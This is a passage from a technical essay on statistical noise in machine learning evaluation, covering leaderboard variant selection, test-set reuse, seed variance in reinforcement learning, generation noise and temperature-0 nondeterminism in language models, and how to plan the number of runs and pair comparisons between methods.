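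Both sides are partly right about the identical copies. If the published intervals are 95% intervals, each score had a standard error of about 11 points, and identical models would differ by 17 points or more about one time in four. The gap is therefore noise, but a company that publishes the higher score exploits that noise. With that standard error, the best of 27 identical variants would gain more than 20 points on average. The operators' estimate of an 11-point gain implies a standard error of about 5, so much of the disagreement about luck depends on how many votes each variant receives.

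Fresh votes work like a new test set if they replace the old ones. If the old votes still count, adding 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 old ones leaves about 60% of the inflation. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still allows a company to test several private variants. Arena labels a score preliminary until the model has collected "enough" votes after release. Fresh votes do not remove the advantage of choosing from more variants, but users get that part of the gain if the company releases the variant it tested.

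Outsiders rarely know how many variants a company tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many hidden variants a developer could have tried before a published lead lost statistical support. Because chance affects variants of one model in similar ways, 27 variants require the same statistical threshold as 5 to 19 independent tries in their scenarios. They applied the method to 394 gaps between neighbouring entries on another leaderboard, the Open LLM Leaderboard. Of these gaps, 391 lacked statistical support even assuming that no one had selected among variants, and one of the remaining three would lose it if the developer had tried three variants.

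### Why reused test sets have done less harm than theory allows

Thousands of papers have reported results on the same public test sets, and each new method builds on earlier ones that scored well. In theory, this could make the scores meaningless. Suppose a competitor makes 1,000 submissions of random guesses to a test with 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Each submission scores slightly above or below 50%. If the competitor reverses the answers in those below 50% and takes a majority vote over all the submissions, the vote will score about 60% on this test set and 50% on any other. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) states that the possible gain from such attacks grows with the square root of the ratio of submissions to test examples.

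In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked whether anything similar had happened by accident. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet. But models that did better on the old test sets also did better on the new ones, by even larger margins. They attribute the drop to slightly harder images rather than to years of reusing the old test sets.

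Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, offers a cleaner test because it splits each test set in two at random. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, while the private part decides the final ranking. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared the two scores in 120 competitions, some with tens of thousands of submissions. They found little overfitting, typically less than one percentage point among top submissions. Most exceptions had unusual splits or very small test sets, one with only 90 public examples. When accuracy is the metric, they suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting.

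Researchers have proposed several reasons why reusing a test set does so little harm. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points out that models' predictions overlap, so testing a thousand models amounts to far fewer independent tries. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that having many classes makes the test set harder to exploit. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a leaderboard that reveals a new score only when a submission clearly improves on the previous best. Researchers who ignore every result that doesn't beat the record similarly use little of the information in the test set.

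Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the Kaggle study, argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) that model rankings often carry over from one dataset to another, even though accuracies do not. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset made to differ from ImageNet in everything but size, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt therefore regards rankings, rather than scores, as the main scientific product of benchmarks.

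### Which kinds of selection this evidence covers

The evidence is strongest for large public test sets that a whole field reuses, where competing models have had similar opportunities to adapt and differ by more than the noise. It is much weaker for small gaps between models. An overfitting effect below one percentage point is small for a Kaggle competition, but it could account for A's entire original lead over B. Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study changes in rank because noise alone can make close competitors swap places.

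It also doesn't cover a paper that reports the best of ten seeds for its own method and a single run of the baseline. That selection favours one side, as it did when 18 of 40 networks overtook a rival. Selection also favours one side when companies test different numbers of private variants, or when a researcher leaves out the datasets on which the new method lost.

Language models raise a further problem because their developers choose their own training data and can train for the test, whereas the ImageNet-era designs learned from the same images. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) model this as a game in which developers direct their later training towards a higher rank. Hardt also warns that rankings averaged over many tasks are less stable, since adding a weak model can change the order of the leaders. One remedy Hardt suggests is to fine-tune every model on the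 same task data before testing it. That makes the models' preparation more equal, but a developer that submits the best of 27 variants still has an advantage over one that trained only one model.

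## Randomness in environments and generated answers

Unlike the image classifiers from methods A and B, a model that plays a game or writes an answer may do something different each time it runs, so a researcher can get different scores from the same trained model.

### Few runs in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions in an environment, such as a game or a simulated robot, bring the most reward. The environment may start each attempt in a different state, and the agent often picks its actions partly at random. During training, this randomness determines which situations the agent learns from, so early luck can affect the rest of training.

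Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained one algorithm, TRPO, ten times to make a simulated two-legged robot run, changing only the random seed. They divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The average learning curves looked like the results of different algorithms, and a significance test averaged over the course of training gave p = 0.0016. Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, so the result would be less surprising if someone had looked for the most uneven split. Even then, a split this uneven should occur by chance at most about one time in five. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

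They also ran three published programs for TRPO with the same settings. The average scores on the running task were 1,939, 834 and 205. These differences are too large to be noise from averaging only five runs, so the choice of program can also bias a comparison.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) studied results based on only a few training runs. The Atari 100k benchmark gives an agent two to three hours of play on each of 26 old video games. Researchers rescale the scores so that random play counts as 0 and an average human as 1. In most earlier papers, they had trained each algorithm three or five times, averaged the scores for each game and reported the median of those averages. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each, then repeatedly drew a few runs from each algorithm's 100 to see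 what a typical paper might have reported.

The medians varied so much that the published order of two algorithms, DER and OTR, may have been wrong. Detecting a 25% improvement took about 25 runs, and a 10% improvement took about 100. The median of a few noisy averages is also biased. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median differed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100 runs, which is more than a third of SPR's lead over a rival.

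"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean over the ordinary mean and the median. With five runs on each of 26 games there are 130 scores, and the researcher discards the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. An ordinary mean can depend on a single game. Two algorithms scored above 50 on a James Bond game, on a scale where an average human scores 1. An agent could score zero on nearly half the games without lowering the median. The interquartile mean is a compromise between the two, but a method that improves only the worst quarter of scores may not raise it.

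To calculate a confidence interval, Agarwal and colleagues use a stratified bootstrap:

1. For each game, draw as many runs as there are, at random and with replacement.
2. Calculate the interquartile mean of all the drawn scores.
3. Repeat this many times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

The intervals were reliable with about ten runs per game but too narrow with three. Every resample keeps the same 26 games, so the intervals measure how much results would vary across new training runs on those games, not how well the algorithm would do on other games.

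Some papers had also scored their agents differently. The paper on the CURL algorithm reported the maximum over several evaluations, while others reported performance at the end of training. CURL had seemed better than DER, but when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in the same way as CURL, it scored far above CURL's published result.

Large differences between runs are still common. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two standard algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. About two thirds of the resulting distributions differed significantly from a bell curve. On a pendulum swing-up task, roughly 30% of the runs of the algorithm PPO failed and scored close to zero, more than a standard deviation below the average. A confidence interval for the average doesn't show such failures. Tanaka and Mahmood prefer to report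 the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, though with only five or ten runs the 5th percentile is close to the worst run's score.

One or two failed runs can greatly change an average over a few seeds. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to devise learning algorithms, tested one of them on driving an underpowered car up a hill. A run either solves this task with a score of about −130 or fails with exactly −200. The algorithm averaged −178.6 over three seeds and −144.9 over ten, with two failures in each set. If a fifth of all runs fail, three seeds will include at least two failures about one time in ten.

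### Testing the same agent again

A low score can come from an unlucky training run or an unlucky test. Reveron-Fonseca separated the two causes by testing 60 trained agents repeatedly on the grid-world task. Half had an LSTM network, which can remember earlier steps, and half had a simpler network without memory. Each agent had 32 steps to pick up a red ball and saw only the part of the map in front of it. It drew its actions at random from learned probabilities, so it could succeed on a map once and fail on it the next time.

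With nₛ training seeds, nₘ test maps and nᵣ tests of each agent on each map, the variance of a method's average score is

seed/nₛ + (seed × map)/(nₛnₘ) + evaluation/(nₛnₘnᵣ) + map/nₘ

The seed term represents real differences between trained agents, and the map term represents differences in how hard the maps are for all agents. The seed × map term represents differences between agents in which maps are hard for them. The evaluation term represents the variation between repeated runs of one agent on one map. The map term cancels if both methods are tested on the same maps and the claim is only about those maps.

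For the agents without memory, the evaluation variance was 0.1313 per attempt. A single pass over 64 maps has a standard deviation of √(0.1313/64), or 4.5 percentage points, so two passes by the same agent would typically differ by about 6 points. This evaluation noise accounted for 37% of the variance between these agents' scores, compared with 16% for the agents with memory. Most of the variation came from training, and repeated tests cannot reduce it. Testing every agent three times lowered the number of seeds needed to detect a 5-point difference only from 43 to 36.

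Repeated tests help much more with the yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had "acquired" the task. An agent passed if it succeeded on at least 75% of 32 maps in two consecutive checks during training. When Reveron-Fonseca reloaded the saved networks and repeated the checks with new random actions, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 agents with memory. The median agent that passed did so after 170,000 of 200,000 training steps, so one unlucky check could leave it little time to pass later. Testing each checkpoint three times would reduce the seeds needed from about a hundred to 46 for detecting a 10-point difference in the share of agents that passed.

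Claims about new maps are harder to support. Getting a 95% interval of ±5 points around the gap between the methods takes 21 seeds for the fixed set of maps, but 178 if the claim covers new maps. For that broader claim, adding maps is far more efficient than adding seeds.

The agents with memory succeeded on 84.0% of the maps and those without it on 58.9%, a gap that noise cannot explain. In a second experiment, Reveron-Fonseca gave a network without memory the number of steps that had passed, and it came within 3.3 points of the LSTM on new maps. The LSTM had apparently used its memory mostly to count steps rather than to remember the scene. These figures come from one small task and one training algorithm, so other tasks will need their own measurements.

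### Generation noise and test-set noise

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws a token at random. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* criticises evaluators for often treating these models as deterministic.

Suppose a model answers a given question correctly with probability u, which is high for easy questions and low for hard ones. The variance of its score on a randomly chosen question then has two parts:

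total variance = variance of u between questions + average of u(1 − u)

By the law of total variance, the variance of a model's score on a randomly chosen question is the sum of two parts. The first is the variance of the model's expected score across questions, which causes test-set noise. The second is the variance among answers to the same question, averaged over questions, which causes generation noise. If a researcher averages the scores of K independent answers to each question, the second part shrinks to 1/K of its size and the first stays the same.

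In an invented example, two equally good models answer 100 questions. Both have a 90% chance on each of 50 easy questions and a 10% chance on each of 50 hard ones. The variance of u is 0.16, the average of u(1 − u) is 0.09, and the total is 0.25. Because both models find the same questions hard, a paired comparison removes the 0.16. The standard error of the gap between the models, in percentage points, is then:

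| | One answer per question | Average of ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Paired | 4.2 | 1.3 |

Averaging alone achieves little because the differences between easy and hard questions remain. Pairing alone leaves the generation noise of both models.

Wang found the same pattern on HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems. For two typical models that each solve about half of the problems, the smallest gap that an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem can detect at the 5% threshold is about 12 points (11 before rounding). Either pairing or averaging over many answers per problem reduces this to about 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

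Across many tests and pairs of models, when each model answered each question once, the variance of the paired difference was close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. That is half the unpaired variance, consistent with Kotawala's finding that pairing roughly halved the number of questions needed. When a paper reports only accuracies, readers can use this formula to check roughly whether a gap is significant. On 500 questions with an accuracy near 50%, the standard error of a gap is about √(0.25/500), or 2.2 points, so a gap below about 4.4 points is not significant.

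The benefit of averaging depends on the models being compared. On the mathematics test MATH500, generation noise was typically at least twice as large as test-set noise in paired comparisons. On SWE-bench Verified, generation noise was about six times as large as test-set noise for two training runs that continued from the same starting model. At that ratio, averaging 36 answers per task would cut the standard error of the difference in scores to about a quarter.

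Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for averaging. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2, though generation noise was the larger part at 0.8 and test-set noise at 0.2. A model that gives the same answer every time is consistently right on some uncertain questions and consistently wrong on others, and which ones it gets right is still partly luck.

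The average over many answers can also be the wrong measure. If one model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and another has a 90% chance, a majority vote over many answers brings both close to 100%, provided the software can recognise equivalent answers. Wang gives another example in which one model has a 10% chance of solving each problem, while a second always solves half of the problems and never solves the others. The second has a much higher average, but if a program can check solutions, as with formal proofs, the first can eventually solve every problem with enough attempts, while the second still solves only half.

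### Long tasks

Agents built on language models take many steps, such as searching files, editing code and running tests, and each step depends on the earlier ones. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much agents' scores vary between runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools) and two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, which produced 60,000 trajectories, each a complete record of one attempt at a task.

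The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The standard deviations were between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Ten draws from a normal distribution span about three standard deviations on average, so even the widest range is unsurprising. A gap of two or three points between single runs of two agents could easily be noise.

These standard deviations measure only generation noise, because every run used the same tasks. The model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks with one scaffold, and the standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. The usual formula √(p(1 − p)/n), which also covers variation from the choice of tasks, gives 2.1 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement on these 500 tasks takes about nine runs per agent at the median level of noise. A claim that the improvement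 extends to other tasks needs more evidence.

Two attempts at the same task usually diverge almost immediately. For DeepSWE-preview with the simpler scaffold and a temperature of 1.0, the median first difference was at the fifth token. Each later token depends on the text before it, so a small change in wording can lead to a different command, result and plan.

In one case, the model Qwen3-32B had to make a small addition to the web framework Django. Two attempts were identical for 93 tokens and then continued with slightly different sentences about searching the code. One attempt went on to search a single file at a guessed location, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The other searched a whole directory and solved the task.

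Early divergence doesn't always change the outcome, however. The strongest combination, the model Devstral-2 with the simpler scaffold, solved an estimated 49.1% of tasks in all five attempts and 76.2% in at least one. About half of the tasks were easy enough to solve by different routes, and about a quarter were never solved. The noise comes from the remaining 27%, which were solved in only some attempts. DeepSWE-preview with the other scaffold solved 15.5% of tasks every time and 52.9% at least once, so chance affected 37% of them.

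Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to produce more variation because small differences have more time to grow, but they did not test this by comparing tasks of different lengths. The noise in a score on a fixed set of tasks depends on how many tasks the agent solves on some runs but not others. A longer task may not add to this noise, because the agent may always solve it or always fail it.

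### Why temperature 0 is not deterministic

Bjarnason and colleagues found that answers varied between runs even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely token and so should give the same answer to the same question. The standard deviations between runs were 1.0 to 1.8 points, no smaller than at the usual settings. For Qwen3-32B with the simpler scaffold, the standard deviation was 1.2 points at temperature 0 and 0.7 at the usual settings, though with ten runs at each setting this difference could be chance.

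The cause is a combination of rounding and shared computing. As in training, changing the order of additions changes the rounding. The calculation that produces a token usually contains no step whose result depends on which parallel thread finishes first, according to a passage from Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The post therefore rejects unpredictable thread timing, a common explanation, as the main cause of the changing order.

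A language model may answer the same prompt differently because of the load on the server. To save time, the server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how many requests arrive at that moment. The software may divide up its sums differently for a batch of 8 than for a batch of 50, which changes the rounding. This usually doesn't affect which token is chosen, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then follows from the new token. A researcher who runs hundreds of tasks in parallel can cause the same variation even on a private machine.

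Thinking Machines Lab published replacement operations whose results do not depend on the batch size. Long agent tasks may still vary for other reasons, such as the time a tool takes to respond.

Temperature 0 does delay the first difference, but for DeepSWE-preview with the simpler scaffold, the median moved only from the fifth token to the 56th, which is still very early in the attempt. Temperature 0 also reduced that agent's score from 31.4% to 20.4%, while Devstral-2 with the same scaffold scored about the same at both temperatures. An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 to make results repeatable may therefore change which model scores higher, and the results still won't be repeatable.

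Even with perfect determinism, a harmless change to the prompt or the model could still send many attempts down different paths.

### Claimed gains in mathematical reasoning

Early in 2025, many groups reported that further training had made small language models much better at mathematics. They often tested the models on AIME 2024, an American competition with 30 problems, where one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested these models with the same software and hardware and suitable settings for each model. They ran the AIME and AMC tests ten times each and three larger tests three times each.

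They first tested nine models 20 times each and reported a standard deviation between runs of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure must refer to something else, such as the range, because independent answers to 30 questions cannot produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points. In their main results, the standard deviation was mostly between 3 and 7 points on AIME 2024. Variation of that size can still produce an apparent gain of 5 or 10 points when each model is run only once.

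Nine of the models came from further reinforcement learning on R1-Distill, a model with 1.5 billion weights from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Average scores for the original and five of the nine, in per cent:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (original) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 71.5 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 75.0 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 72.5 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | 24.0 | 79.5 |
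| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 78.8 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 76.2 |

The developers of the three Open-RS models reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. They concluded that only DeepScaleR had improved robustly. The developers of two of the other models had trained them to give shorter answers rather than more accurate ones.

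This verdict seems too harsh on FastCuRL. It leads the original model by 7.6 points on AIME 2024 and 4.7 points on AIME 2025, each with a standard error of 2.0 points from generation noise, and it scored higher than DeepScaleR on AMC 2023. One of the paper's charts compares the models' average gains with the spread of single runs of R1-Distill, but an average of ten runs is about three times as precise as a single run. Caution is still reasonable because each AIME has only 30 problems, so a different set could change either model's lead by several points.

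Other kinds of training produced more reliable gains. Reinforcement learning clearly improved models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. One such model with 7 billion weights rose from 64.3% on MATH500 to between 76.5% and 79.4%, depending on the training method, but the developer's own instruction-trained version reached 82.9%. Training on worked solutions from larger models also produced large gains. OpenThinker scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for the model it started from.

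Some real gains on one test did not carry over to another. A method called LIMR raised a model's score on AIME 2024 from 20.7% to 30.7%, but on AIME 2025 the score went from 8.7% to 7.8%. Generation noise cannot explain this contrast. Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect that such methods had adapted too closely to the older test, though the newer problems were also much harder for this model.

Some of the original papers had averaged 64 answers to each question, others had used a single answer, and temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that the same model's average score on AIME 2024 varied by up to 8 points between five computer clusters. Hardware may explain only part of that range, because averages of ten runs on each of five clusters would typically span more than 4 points by chance.

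Testing a released model repeatedly does not measure the variation between training runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, reports a standard deviation of about 5 points across training seeds. With that much noise, detecting a 5-point improvement takes 16 training runs of each method, and detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 99.

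## Planning the runs: what to vary and how often

A researcher who can run each method ten times has to decide what to vary between runs. Researchers usually change only the seed, but the choice of data and the hyperparameter search also involve chance.

### Which sources of variation are largest

Most later work builds on measurements that Bouthillier and colleagues published in 2021. They used five tasks: classifying small photographs (CIFAR-10), outlining objects in photographs, judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), deciding whether one text implies another (RTE) and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each task, they varied one source of randomness 200 times and held the others fixed.

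Bouthillier and colleagues varied the data by drawing a new training set from the whole collection each time, with replacement, and testing on examples left out. This caused more variance than any other source. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the training examples. To measure the effect of tuning, they repeated the hyperparameter search 20 times with up to 200 trials each. The searches ended at different settings, and the resulting scores varied about as much, on average, as they did with new initial weights.

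The variance from the data was mostly test-set noise. On the three classification tasks it was close to what the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) predicts, so a researcher can estimate it before training. A larger test set would reduce its share of the total variance. The initial weights may also account for a low share because three of the five tasks started from pretrained networks. In the two language tasks, only the final layer had random initial weights.

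More recent data show that the largest source depends on the task. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, analysed public collections of networks trained with different seeds, including 25 versions of the language model BERT. The table compares the spread between runs on the same test set with the spread that the formula gives for new test sets, both in percentage points:

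| Task | Test examples | Runs | Spread between runs | Spread from the choice of test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1.36 | 0.50 |
| RTE | 277 | 25 | 6.09 | 2.90 |
| SST-2 | 872 | 25 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| MNLI | 9,815 | 25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |

Test-set noise is larger than training noise on SST-2 and MNLI, as Bouthillier and colleagues would expect, but training noise is larger on the other two datasets, where some runs end up much worse than the rest.

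The training data can also matter more than the seed. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports training software agents by reinforcement learning on three separate batches of data, with eight seeds for each. The batch accounted for about 16% to 22% of the variance in two settings and 48% in the hardest one, while the seed accounted for at most 10% in any setting. But the batch estimates come from only three batches, and the seed estimates include only the effect a seed has across all batches. In one setting, more than half of the variance was left over after accounting for the separate effects of seed and batch, and much of it could come from seeds that did well with one batch and badly with another.

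Sometimes one seed controls several sources of randomness without the researcher noticing. In *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026), the seed also determined the test problems, drawn from only five to ten per domain. Two of the three seeds gave the same problems and scores 1.5 points apart, while the third gave different problems and moved the score by 11 points.

### Why repeating only the seed gives false precision

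Runs that share a test set, a training set or a hyperparameter search also share the luck that came with it, so their scores are correlated. Suppose each of k scores has variance V, and every pair of scores has correlation r. The variance of their sum is made up of k variances, each equal to V, and k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to rV. Dividing by k² gives

variance of the average = V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × rV

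As the number of runs grows, the first term shrinks to zero but the second approaches rV. If r is 0.2, the variance never falls below 0.2V, the variance that five independent runs would give. Twenty runs give the same variance as 4.2 independent ones, and a hundred give the same variance as 4.8.

A researcher can't detect this problem from the scores alone. Correlated scores lie closer together than independent ones, so the observed variance is only about (1 − r)V. With 20 runs and r = 0.2, the usual calculation gives a standard error of √(0.8V/20), or 0.20√V. The true standard error is 0.49√V, so the confidence interval is less than half as wide as it should be.

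The correlation can be much higher than 0.2. By Jordan's figures for the 64-epoch networks on CIFAR-10, it is about 0.6 (0.18²/0.23²), so no number of seeds can give as much information as two independent runs.

When two methods are tested on the same images, some of the luck in which images were chosen affects both equally and cancels out. The part that favours one method does not cancel, and neither does the luck in each method's hyperparameter search. But if the claim is only about this particular test set, the choice of images is not a source of error, and Knopov and Shvai show that the spread between runs is then the right measure of uncertainty.

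### Tuning once and varying the rest

The ideal procedure uses a new data split, new seeds and a new hyperparameter search for every repetition. If each search has 40 trials, ten repetitions take about 400 training runs. A faster procedure searches once and reuses the settings for all ten repetitions, which takes about 50 training runs. In the experiments by Bouthillier and colleagues, 100 repetitions took 1,070 hours with the ideal procedure and 21 hours with the faster one.

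They then carried out the cheaper procedure 20 times on each task to see how much its average varied. The table shows how many ideal repetitions it was worth once further runs no longer helped:

| What varied after a single search | Equivalent number of ideal repetitions |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | at most 2 |
| Data split | 2 to 10 |
| Everything except tuning | 2 to 100 |

Varying more sources scatters the single scores more widely but makes their average more precise, because the scores share less of the same random variation. It also takes no extra computation. The range in the last row is wide because tasks differ. On some tasks a single search was nearly as good as a hundred, while on others chance in that search remained the main source of error. Varying everything except the search also does not correct an unfair search space.

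Eve and colleagues measured how much repeated splitting is worth in terms of test data. On tissue scans and customer reviews, averaging over 20 random splits was as precise as testing once on up to about 11 times as many examples. If K is the number of splits, the gain is roughly

K/(1 + (K − 1)ω)

This has the same form as the formula for correlated runs. ω is the share of the data in each test set multiplied by the correlation between two networks' errors on examples in both their test sets. If each test set holds a fifth of the data and that correlation is 0.5, ω is 0.1 and 20 splits give about as much information as seven times the test data. Researchers can estimate ω after three splits and stop early if it is high.

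Repeated splits are also more likely to reveal rare failures. On the customer reviews, BERT had a slightly higher average accuracy than another language model, XLM-RoBERTa. Yet XLM-RoBERTa won about 70% to 85% of single-split comparisons, because it was usually better but occasionally failed to learn. BERT had the higher average in 56% of attempts with 20 splits, compared with 24% with a single split. A user who can notice a failed run and repeat it may still prefer XLM-RoBERTa.

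Researchers cannot always split the data again. Scores from a new split are not comparable with published scores on the official test set, and nobody repeats the pretraining of a large language model for each split. In such cases, researchers can keep the split fixed, vary everything else, and use the results on individual test examples to calculate the test-set noise separately.

### How many runs a gap requires

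Let σ be the standard deviation between runs. If each method has n independent runs, the gap between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). As with test examples, 80% power at the 5% threshold requires a true gap of 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

n = 2 × 2.8² × (σ/gap)² ≈ 16 × (σ/gap)²

One image network that Huang trained had a standard deviation of 0.44 points. Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. With that standard deviation, detecting a gap of 0.5 points takes 13 runs of each method, and a gap of 0.2 points takes about 76.

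The formula also gives the smallest gap that a fixed number of runs can reliably detect, about 4σ/√n. With five runs of each method and a spread of 0.44, that is 0.8 points. Dufour and colleagues use a more lenient rule for image generators, 2σ/√n, and conclude that five seeds can detect a gap of about 0.25 FID. With five runs of each method, a gap of that size is only 1.4 standard errors, and two equally good methods would differ by at least that much about one time in six.

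Showing that two methods are equally good requires a separate calculation. The researcher first chooses a margin below which a difference would not matter, then checks whether the confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within that margin in both directions. If the methods really are identical, Knopov and Shvai's formula gives about 17 × (σ/margin)² runs of each method for 80% power, and slightly more are needed when that number is small.

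Their example compares two ways of training an image model, with two runs of each. The averages differed by 0.56 points of AUROC, and the margin for treating the methods as equal was 1 point. With a spread of 0.8 points, two runs of each method had about a 3% chance of confirming equality. The comparison would have needed 12 runs of each if the methods were identical, and about 42 if the true difference was 0.56 points.

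### When the spread itself is uncertain

These calculations need a value for σ, and researchers often estimate it from three runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* gives a standard deviation of 4.4 points for its three Greek runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points. The number of runs needed grows with the square of σ. Detecting a 5-point gap would take 4 runs of each method if σ were 2.3, 13 if it were 4.4, and about 480 if it were 27.7.

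A pilot with five runs of each method narrows the range considerably, but it still tends to make the main experiment too small. Knopov and Shvai simulated this by drawing a pilot from the 1,000 CIFAR-10 runs, calculating the number of runs needed to confirm equality with 80% power, and then drawing that many new runs. About two thirds of the pilots led to too few runs, and the actual power was 66% for one margin and 60% for a tighter one.

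One reason is that a variance estimated from a few runs is more often too low than too high. Another is that bad runs are rare in this collection. Ten pilot runs include none of the worst 5% of seeds about 60% of the time.

Planning with a cautiously high estimate of σ largely solves the problem. Knopov and Shvai replaced the estimated variance with the upper limit of a one-sided 80% confidence interval, which for two groups of five runs means multiplying it by about 1.7. Power rose to 80% and 78%, while the typical main experiment grew from 9 to 14 runs of each method for the wider margin and from 24 to 39 for the tighter one. They advise leaving the pilot runs out of the final test, since reusing them makes the number of runs depend on the results.

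### Comparing a method with itself

A simple way to check the noise level is to run the baseline twice with different seeds, since any gap between the two results is noise. If that gap is as large as the improvement a researcher hopes to report from single runs, those runs cannot support the claim.

The Greek study shows how much work this check can save. When fine-tuning didn't raise the model's accuracy, the researchers spent several weeks on the training data and built five more collections before retraining one recipe with new seeds. The scores spanned 7.7 points, more than any difference they had been interpreting, and they withdrew five conclusions. They recommend doing this check before testing variations of a method.

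Researchers predicted that training on the examples with the best-structured reasoning would give a gain of more than 2 points. The score was 69.5% with 15,607 examples chosen this way and 69.0% with the same number chosen at random.

Repeating a run only once can make the noise look smaller than it is. Two of the three Greek runs scored 76.2% and 76.4%, and with only those two, the noise would have seemed negligible. Two runs of the same recipe land within a third of a standard deviation of each other nearly one time in five.

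The range between single runs is also too strict a threshold for averages. One difference between recipes in the Greek study was 6.9 points, less than the 7.7-point range, but it was averaged over 15 separately trained models and had a p-value of 0.0008. The check also has to cover every measure the researcher plans to report, because changing the seed can affect measures differently. Accuracy varied by 7.7 points across the three seeds, but the model reasoned in Greek every time, with a typical length of 132 to 152 words.

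A researcher with many runs of one method can also use them to test the statistical procedure. Huang randomly divided 50 runs of the same network into two groups of 25 and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups. Across 5,000 random divisions for each of nine combinations of network and dataset, the interval wrongly excluded zero 4.9% of the time on average, very close to the intended 5%.

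### Sharing seeds and splits between methods

The researcher can also run both methods under the same conditions and average the differences within each pair. If the two scores in a pair have correlation ρ and the same standard deviation σ, the variance of the average difference is

2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the number of runs needed, a correlation of zero leaves it unchanged, and a negative correlation increases it. The value of ρ depends on what the paired runs share.

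Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, simulated an economy of 100 households in which a learning program set taxes, with or without a universal basic income. Over 22 shared seeds, the two policies' results were strongly correlated, with coefficients from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the 95% interval for the change in wealth inequality was −0.097 to 0.018 without pairing and −0.052 to −0.027 with it. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determines which of a few tax regimes the program settles into, and that the basic income changes only the details.

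Ordinary network training often lacks such a link, because small differences between methods soon make their training diverge. In Knopov and Shvai's comparison of two ways of training an image model, the two methods' scores for individual images had a correlation of 0.878 when the seeds matched and 0.876 when they did not. This evidence comes from only four runs, but it suggests that the networks agreed because the images were the same, and that sharing a seed did not increase the agreement.

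Sharing data splits is more promising because a split with many hard test images lowers both scores. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) gives this as the reason for pairing, but its protocol shares the seed and keeps the test set fixed, so the argument does not apply to its own design. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend drawing, say, ten splits and training both methods on each. They also advise sharing seeds when in doubt, arguing that it cannot hurt.

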